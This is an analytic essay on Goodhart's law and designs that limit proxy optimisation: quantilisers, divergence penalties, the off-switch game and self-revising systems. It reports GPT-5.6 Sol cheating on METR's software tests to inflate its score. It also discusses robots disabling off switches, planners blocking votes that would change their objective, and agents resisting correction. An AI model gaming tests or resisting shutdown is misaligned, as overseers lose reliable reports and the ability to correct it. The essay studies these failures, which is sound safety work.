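While there is unused land, the planner gains 1 hectare of housing per unit of distance, the steepest possible gain. Along the line a + b = 10, the gain is only 0.71 because the planner is also moving away from parks. If θ is 63 degrees, sin θ is 0.89 and the planner stops at 8 hectares of housing. If θ is 27 degrees, sin θ is 0.45 and the planner continues.

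This is exactly right for the goal a + 2b, since V peaks at 12. But suppose the designer knows only that the angle is at most 63 degrees, and the true goal is 2a + b. The planner still stops at 8 hectares, where V is 18 instead of 20. The rule guards against loss under every goal within the limit, so V usually falls short of its maximum under the actual goal.

To find out how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated environments, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds, with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of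 the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

The 19.3% figure comes from these random rewards and tiny worlds and counts falls of any size, so it is not an estimate for real systems. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, nearly all of the pairs in such an experiment are hackable, but only about a fifth showed the rise and fall, so a pair can be hackable without leading to actual harm. Hand-written proxies may do worse. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which such proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

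The rule also depends on knowing the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the designer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. They suggest estimating θ by checking some policies against an expensive but reliable measure, such as expert judgement.

A small mistake in the rewards can also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this for proxies that reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. It describes an agent that earns a large reward at its goal but then has to spend a long time elsewhere before it can return. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 100, that each return takes about 1,000 steps, and that the proxy mistakenly gives 5 per step for waiting at a stopping point on the way. An agent that keeps going to the goal earns about 0.1 per step, while one that waits forever earns 5 per step on the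 proxy and nothing under the true reward. This proxy leaves nothing out, but it fails because it also rewards something that is useful only as a means to the goal.

### Is there a universal law?

Many people state Goodhart's law as if it held for any goal and any imperfect proxy. Stuart Armstrong gives a simple counterexample in the blog post *All I know is Goodhart*. A nail factory's owner wants nails, and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 nails a day, and a powerful optimiser then converts it to making plain rods:

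| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: pieces of metal | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Goal 1: nails | 1,000 | 0 |
| Goal 2: twice the pieces of metal, minus the nails | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |

The two goals always differ from the proxy by the same amount, but in opposite directions. Maximising the proxy ruins one goal and serves the other, so we cannot conclude that maximising a proxy will do harm just because it is imperfect. If we thought the two goals equally likely, the differences would cancel on average, and maximising the proxy would be the right choice.

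Armstrong replies that the second goal is strange, and that people who invoke Goodhart's law have goals like the first in mind. This seems right, but it turns the law into a claim about what people want. One commenter on the post argues that the law applies when the true goal is already satisfied unusually well compared with what the world would otherwise provide, because a large change is then more likely to do harm than good. Neth's Actual Balance is a similar but more precise assumption that the present already contains enough of some omitted attribute for its loss to outweigh anything the proxy could add.

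Knowing that a proxy will eventually fail also does little to show when to stop. Armstrong points out that knowing that maximising the proxy is worse than some default policy rules out more than half of the candidate goals. A commenter objects that an optimiser could find another high-scoring policy that this knowledge does not rule out. Another commenter describes a person who knows that the true goal is a weighted sum with one term the proxy omits, but not how much spare capacity there is or how much the omitted term matters. The town's planner would be in the same position, because building more is right if there is plenty of unused land but may be wrong from the first hectare if there is none.

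The law is also ambiguous about how much optimisation it refers to. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme. The paper calls this the weak version because the hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation would lead to extinction and how that amount depends on the goal.

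The difference matters because "for every goal, some amount of optimisation is harmful" does not imply "some amount of optimisation is harmful for every goal". Suppose residents' goal is V = ln a + w ln b, where the weight w measures how much they care about parks. The planner starts with 2 hectares of each and maximises housing. V falls back to its starting value when the remaining area of park is:

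| Weight w on parks | Park remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 hectares |
| 0.1 | About 20 square centimetres |
| 0.01 | Far less than the size of an atom |

For each of these weights, enough optimisation by the planner makes things worse than at the start. But no single amount is enough for every weight, and for the lowest weight no real planner could optimise that far. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, likewise, how low the floor has to be depends on the goal, the proxy and the level of harm. The theorem therefore cannot show that a particular system, with a particular amount of optimisation, will do harm.

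Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test the usual argument for their hypothesis, but take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. One condition is that the things people care about must not be basic building blocks of the model, because much of the argument depends on how hard they are to define. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not meet this condition, because its building blocks are attributes such as community well-being. A suitable model must also let the optimiser act in ways its designer did not foresee, or get round restrictions in some other way, yet be simple enough for experts to prove which strategies are near-optimal. Each condition makes the model more complex, so Kovarik and colleagues think a formal test may be extremely difficult.

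### A score that rose without the work

Recent AI models provide measured cases in which a score and the task behind it came apart. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated, and the estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

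| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement, partly because the test contains few long tasks. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same way, but it also thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. The figures therefore show how far cheating can raise the score, but not how much of the cheating came from optimisation pressure in training.

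## Designs that limit, doubt or revise the objective

A designer who cannot write a complete objective can still build a system that stops short of maximising an incomplete one, treats it as uncertain, or revises it during operation. Each approach drops an assumption behind the earlier results and has its own drawbacks.

### Quantilisers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the optimiser eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible value. A quantiliser chooses at random among high-scoring actions instead of maximising the proxy. It starts from a base policy, such as the way people usually do a task, and ranks that policy's actions by proxy score. It then picks from the top share q, keeping the base policy's relative frequencies. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015)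 summarises that paper.

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser takes each action in the top 1% a hundred times as often as the base policy would, and never takes any others. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q = 100 times that of the base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, because it takes the top-scoring action every time, even if that action is disastrous.

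Choosing the best of 100 samples has the same limit, since a disastrous action can be chosen only if one of the 100 draws produces it. But if proxy scores are normally distributed, the quantiliser's score averages 2.67 standard deviations above the base average, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Taylor proves that no strategy can achieve a higher average proxy score under the same cap on how much more likely any action can become. The cap also rules out the strategy that defeats KL penalties under heavy tails, which can require making a rare answer 100 million times as likely.

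The same cap limits the benefits. If people would solve a problem only once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantiliser solves it at most once in ten million.

The guarantee weakens when decisions build on each other. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the base policy takes each of them 1% of the time, so it causes the disaster once in a million attempts. If those actions also make up the top 1% at each step, a system that quantilises every step takes all three and always causes the disaster. Quantilising whole plans restores the limit of 100 times the base policy's risk, but it also limits the system's improvement on the base policy to a single factor of 100, however long the plan is.

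Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. Taylor assumed that the omitted part of the goal can only lower an action's value. If instead half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, these effects average zero under the base policy, but a 0.5-quantiliser may sample only from the harmful half. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base policy has any guarantee. If only the hidden harms have a limit, either imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee.

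The blog post *when to use quantilization* lists three conditions for a suitable task. A modest improvement on human performance must be enough, the proxy and the human demonstrations must together cover everything important, and the quantiliser must not make rare, very large benefits rarer. One commenter suggests a version for schools, in which teachers earn a bonus for reaching a threshold, so that good teachers can pass without drilling their pupils. A reply points out that this scheme does not limit how far teachers might exploit the test.

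Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, so a maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers achieved higher true rewards than maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines, but the results support this across all three tasks only for the comparison with maximisers. The experiments are better evidence that quantilisers avoid bad extremes than that they improve on copying people.

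### Penalties for leaving the base policy

A penalty is a softer limit, but not every penalty provides a guarantee. Carey considers systems that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to demonstrations. When the range of actions is continuous, such a system's losses can be unbounded, because the base policy takes any exact action with probability zero and so provides no information about that action's hidden harm.

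In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a penalty from the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the base policy. In their traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is low total commuting time. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a system that maximises average speed blocks the ramps onto the motorway, so cars already on it move freely while others wait indefinitely.

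Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average ratio of new to old probability over what the new policy does, minus 1. For a q-quantiliser the ratio is always 1/q, so χ² is 1/q − 1. For a single decision with normally distributed proxy scores, the bound gives the correlation that guarantees a quantiliser does no worse than its base:

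| Share q | χ² | Gain in proxy | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 3.37 | 0.994 |

These requirements are strict because they must hold for every true reward with the given correlation. When the error was independent and normally distributed, selecting the best of 1,000 still helped at a correlation of only 0.71.

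Skalse and colleagues required that the proxy and the true reward never disagree about which of two policies is better, a condition almost no proxy meets. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the new policy does no worse than the base policy. Their lower bound on the improvement in true reward is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises the bound cannot have a lower true reward than the base policy. But the base policy may itself maximise the bound, so improvement is not guaranteed.

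Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the usual KL penalty on actions. First, they replace KL with χ², which grows with the ratio of new to old probability rather than with its logarithm. An action that becomes 1,000 times as likely contributes 999 to the average in χ² but only 6.9 in KL. Second, they apply the penalty to how often the policy visits each situation as well as to what it does there. If a policy gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step, each action looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone generally cannot provide a guarantee like theirs.

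They compared the penalties in five environments, and the median true rewards were as follows (higher is better, with traffic and glucose in thousands):

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
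| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For the language model, the two kinds of χ² penalty are the same, because each answer is a single decision. The χ² penalty's advantage over KL in that test is smaller than the spread between KL training runs. The glucose result is much stronger evidence for penalising situations. But every figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not have identified that strength. The theory gives a recommended strength, but this depends on r, which is also unknown without some measurements of the true reward.

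Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation. If p is the gain in proxy, they guarantee a gain in true reward of at least

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

With r = 0.8, p = 1 and χ² = 1, the newer bound guarantees a gain of 0.8, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees 0.5. The newer bound measures the guaranteed gain more accurately, but both bounds become positive when p² exceeds (1 − r²)χ², so the newer one does not certify any additional policies as better than the base.

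Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in five environments, which is unsurprising because their method maximises the worst case. They also report higher average rewards and less variation across a large range of correlations, which is more informative.

Other recent designs apply similar limits when a system chooses between candidates, without retraining the system. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that are unusual for the language model. This works only if the penalty is small for ordinary answers and large for those whose scores are unreliable. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) extends the χ² approach to robots that plan by sampling possible actions. It derives a limit on how strongly the planner may favour high scores, and the planner can check this limit using the weights it gives its samples.

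### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Training never fully achieves its objective, because models have limited capacity and see limited data, and training stops before reaching the optimum. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants. Maier and colleagues say developers cannot know whether the proxy's error has a heavier tail than the true goal, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. They conclude that the point where further optimisation starts to work against the true goal "cannot be located ex ante". They also expect highly optimised agents to resist correction, which would make crossing that point irreversible.

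The claim about location is too strong, because people can often rate an answer without being able to define what makes it good. Suppose an answer whose proxy score is at percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a true quality of u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality then rises with the score until about the 95th percentile and falls to 0.62 at the 99th and 0.09 at the 99.9th. The best of n answers has an average quality of n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100):

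| Answers compared | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the winner | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A developer can estimate the peak at ten from a sample of ordinary answers that people have rated, before selecting the best of ten. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds such a peak from paired proxy and true rewards. HedgeTune recovered the peak for three selection methods.

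They also claim to prove that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter. This is too general. If the quality in the example is u − u¹⁰⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so that the answers with the very highest scores are excellent again, the average peaks at 0.82 with ten answers, falls to 0.18 with 1,000 and rises to 0.91 with 100,000. For best-of-n, the claim holds if quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases.

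*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a rule that usually, but not always, picks the highest-scoring answer. It argues that when the proxy has errors, each number of answers has a best strength of selection. But that optimum comes from balancing two terms of an upper bound, so the true reward may peak elsewhere.

Maier and colleagues are closer to being right when few ratings fall in the range that matters. In the first example, the collapse happens in the top 1% of answers. A sample of 1,000 rated answers would include about ten from that range, but a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none. Ratings of ordinary behaviour also help little if optimisation leads to plans that people have never seen or cannot judge.

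Their claim that actively harmful optimisation is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI is also weaker than they suggest, because not knowing how the tails compare is not evidence that they compare badly. Their argument does not determine where the limit should be, either. Nobody can tell whether stopping early leaves a safety margin unless they can locate the breaking point. A lower limit may still reduce the risk, but restricting a model's capacity, one of their two proposals, may not help much. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a smaller language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a larger one.

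### A machine that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell criticises the usual model of AI, in which a machine takes its objective for granted. Whatever its objective, such a machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, quotes this line.

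In an assistance game, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's true goal, but the robot does not know exactly what that goal is and has to infer it from what the person does. The robot treats instructions and corrections as evidence about the goal. This design drops the assumption, common to the theorems about proxies, that the system maximises a fixed proxy.

In the off-switch game, the robot has three options. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The expected values are:

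| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act without permission | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot in the example should ask only if the person's error rate is below the probability that the action is bad. When the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, that probability is 1%, so a person with a 5% error rate is too unreliable to ask and the robot acts without permission.

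For normally distributed beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², they give the robot's incentive to ask as

σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's approval to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot).

The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions are related to the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if they were unrelated. Uncertainty about the goal is therefore not enough by itself, because a robot that cannot learn anything more about the goal behaves exactly as if its objective were the average of the possible ones.

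*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first signals a preference. When the person is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, as the third row of the table illustrates.

### When deference ends

One objection is that the robot will stop deferring once it has learned what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own result supports this, since a robot that is certain of an action's value has no reason to consult a person who might make a mistake. They reply that a robot may know a person's preferences exactly and still lack some fact that the person knows. A planner may know how much residents value housing and parks, for example, but not that a particular field floods. A robot missing such a fact is uncertain about the value of its action,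 so it still has reason to ask. If it is also certain of the relevant facts, and right about them, its owner loses little when it stops asking.

An overconfident robot is a more serious problem. Suppose it believes that the action is good with 99% probability, but the evidence justifies only 60%. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, the robot acts without permission and gets an average of 2, instead of the 5.5 it would get by asking first. If the designer gave harm a prior probability of zero, no correction could change the robot's belief, because updating a zero probability leaves it at zero.

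The designer could respond by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In the example, this protects against overconfidence with little loss. A robot that puts the probability at 60% when 99% is correct will ask and get 9.4 instead of 9.8. Real questions take time, however, and the example has only one possible action. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

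Deference is also sometimes the wrong aim. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the toddler switch it off. But a designer who allows for such cases has to specify whose judgement the robot should trust, and a mistake in that choice would let it ignore people it should obey.

Their game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. The model covers a single decision, so it does not show how a robot would behave over years of learning.

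### Revising the objective during operation

The objective has to be revised before the system makes changes that nobody can reverse. The planner in the town with 10 hectares could ask residents, before using each new hectare, whether they would prefer housing or a park. Starting from 2 hectares of each, their answers would lead to 5 hectares of each, the best possible result. If the planner asked only after filling the spare land with houses that could not be demolished, the town would be left with 8 hectares of housing and 2 of park.

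Continual feedback creates a new opportunity for manipulation. A planner rewarded for approval may get more of it by surveying only people who want houses. Repeated updating may also never settle if people's behaviour changes with each update, as Perdomo and colleagues showed in their strong-response example.

Ashby had earlier proposed a design for a system that revises itself, which he called ultrastable. Besides the ordinary feedback loop, it has a second loop that monitors its essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for the system to survive. When one of them leaves its limits, the second loop keeps changing how the first one works until the variable returns.

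Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 to demonstrate this. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing away from a central position. Each magnet's movement affected the others, and the connections determined whether a push died out or grew. When a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings. The switches kept moving until their combined settings kept all four magnets near the centre.

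A thermostat with crossed wires cools the room when it should heat it, and more precise temperature readings would not help. An ultrastable thermostat would change its wiring when the room became too cold, whatever the cause. Ashby's law still applies, because rewiring cannot make a weak heater strong enough, but the designer no longer has to know in advance which response suits which disturbance.

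The drawback is that the system has to fail before it changes, and it must survive both the failure and the search. The homeostat has 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If only one works and the machine tries one at random each second, the search takes four and a half days on average, too long for an overheating patient to survive. If each unit can instead find its correct setting independently and keep it, the average search takes less than a minute, which the patient could survive.

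An ultrastable system revises its means but not its ends. The homeostat changes its own connections, but its designer set the limits on the magnets. If the essential variable is the reading of a thermostat with a lamp under it, the second loop will keep that reading within its limits even though the lamp makes it misleading.

### Is the rule for revising itself fixed?

Critics can object that any design that revises its objective only moves the fixed objective up a level. An assistance game still has a fixed prior and a fixed method of learning from people. If a third loop revises the homeostat's limits, something fixed must govern that loop too.

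The objection is correct, but the results on omitted attributes apply to systems that maximise an incomplete score and can sacrifice what it omits to gain more of what it includes, not to every fixed rule. A system told to "build as much housing as possible" could build over the parks, for example. The rule "build what residents choose at the next vote" is also fixed, but it lets residents protect the parks even if the designer never thought of them.

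The problem returns if the system maximises its score across revisions. Suppose a planner can score 9 a year if housing remains the objective and 5 if residents vote to add parks. A planner that maximises its total over ten years then has a reason to prevent the vote. A planner that considers only the current year has no reason to prevent the vote or to ensure that it takes place. Soares and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they tried to modify an agent's objective so that it would accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best result of that work as an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

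A regress can also stop outside the system. A thermostat needs no rule for revising its target if a household decides when to turn the dial. This works as long as the household notices when the target is wrong and the thermostat cannot influence who turns the dial.

### When a fixed objective is the better choice

Carey notes that machine learning has often been most successful when the reward fully matched what the designer wanted. In chess, winning is the goal itself, so a program that maximises wins does not need to be uncertain about its objective. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly attributes over-optimisation to the use of a learned model as the reward. It calls the problem "fundamental and unavoidable" with such rewards and contrasts them with traditional reward functions, which aim to capture the whole task. But traditional reward functions can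 also miss part of the task, as test scores do when the ministry judges schools by them.

A fixed, incomplete objective can also be safe if the system has few ways to act. A thermostat's target temperature does not account for the furniture, but a thermostat cannot burn the furniture to heat the room. If the heater has only four settings, an engineer can test each one. The same objective would be much riskier in a robot that could put furniture in the fireplace.

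Fixed objectives are easier to predict and audit than learned ones. An inspector can test a lift controller against its written specification and know that its objective will stay the same. If the controller learns its objective from passengers, the inspector also has to check the learning rule, the data and the effect of every update. Anyone who can influence the feedback can also influence the objective. For example, a passenger who repeatedly presses a button might make the controller favour one floor.

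These advantages depend on both the objective and the world staying the same. A lift controller designed to minimise average waiting time may work well in an office building but leave patients waiting if the building becomes a hospital. Somebody then has to change the objective, but the inspector's January certificate does not show that it needs changing.
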